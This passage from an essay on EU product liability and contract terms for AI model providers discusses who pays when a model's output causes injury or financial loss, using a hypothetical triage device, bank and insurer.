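The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) settles an old argument by treating software as a product, even when customers use it through the cloud. It treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. That passage doesn't name general-purpose models, but a model is software, and its provider would struggle to argue otherwise. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that component makers can be liable along with the maker of the finished product.

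If the triage device tells a patient in Lyon to rest and the patient then has a heart attack, the patient could claim against the device maker, and probably the model provider too, without proving negligence. The provider couldn't avoid liability by showing that the model worked well when it first went on sale, because a product stays within a manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. Januschewsky notes that a faulty update can itself lead to liability.

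In its defence, the provider could still argue that the fault lay in the design of the device, for example because the maker had ignored a published limit on message length. It might also argue that the advice was mere information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court used similar reasoning when it ruled that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product just because it had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The information argument seems weaker for a triage app, whose purpose is to work out advice for one patient, but no court has yet tested it under the new rules.

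The patient also has to find out that the model was at fault. The directive helps by introducing duties to disclose evidence in court, as the law firm Gibson Dunn explains in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). But someone who simply felt worse after using an app may never think of suing.

The other two products in the three-firm case fall almost entirely outside the directive. It entitles people to compensation for death, injury, property damage and some loss of data, but not for purely financial loss or discrimination. A bank that lends too much because of an incomplete memo has no claim, and neither does a customer whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French news site ActuIA, likewise says that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries, but not for money the agent loses.

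A developer that releases free software outside any commercial activity isn't liable, but a manufacturer that builds it into a product is. A company that publishes a model's weights for free to attract paying customers may find it harder than a university to claim this exemption.

The European Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to bring them back. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI Act's recent amendments, replied that the Act already provides a full rulebook. But rules for developers don't compensate the bank or the refused claimant, for whom the gap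 in the directive is widest.

### What the contracts promise

Those firms have to rely mainly on their contracts, which protect them against some risks much better than others. In its *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, OpenAI promises to cover API customers, with some exceptions, if someone claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. That promise does not cover losses from a credit memo that leaves out a breached loan condition.

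For other losses, the provider may owe little. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), a page from a site that tracks companies' contracts, quotes a clause that limits OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer paid in the last 12 months. Under that clause, a device maker that paid $20,000 a month could recover at most $240,000, which might not cover one serious injury. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher limit.

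Such a clause can't take away an injured patient's rights in Europe, because companies can't exclude or limit their liability under the directive by contract, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. But that rule protects only the patient. If the device maker pays the patient and then asks the provider to contribute, the limit in their contract may still apply, and the device maker, as the smaller company, could end up paying for a fault that only the provider could have repaired.

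Providers' rules on regulated uses also put most of the work on the customer. OpenAI's rule on professional involvement was about medicine. Anthropic's September 2025 policy covered more fields, requiring a qualified professional to review advice in areas such as healthcare, finance and insurance, but only when the advice went to consumers. The triage device would break that rule, which would not apply to the bank's internal assistant.

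Test features are riskier still. xAI, which makes the Grok models, offers them "as is", warns that they may contain errors, and has customers use them at their own risk. A device maker would be foolish to put a test feature in a product for patients.

Model providers tend to give short notice of changes by the standards of regulated products. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. That is probably too short for the retesting that a high-risk device needs. A small customer can ask for longer notice and the right to audit the provider, but has little to offer in return.

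Legislators can strengthen a regulated firm's bargaining position with its supplier by deciding what their contract must contain. Under the EU's DORA, a financial firm that uses a technology supplier for a critical or important function must have a contract with rights to inspect and audit that supplier. A provider that refuses these terms can't properly sell to any European bank for such work, so even a small bank can insist on them. Device regulators could do something similar by accepting hosted models in high-risk devices only if the contract guarantees notice of changes and a period when both the old and new versions run. Providers that wanted medical customers would have to agree, but some might decide the medical market was too small to justify the effort.
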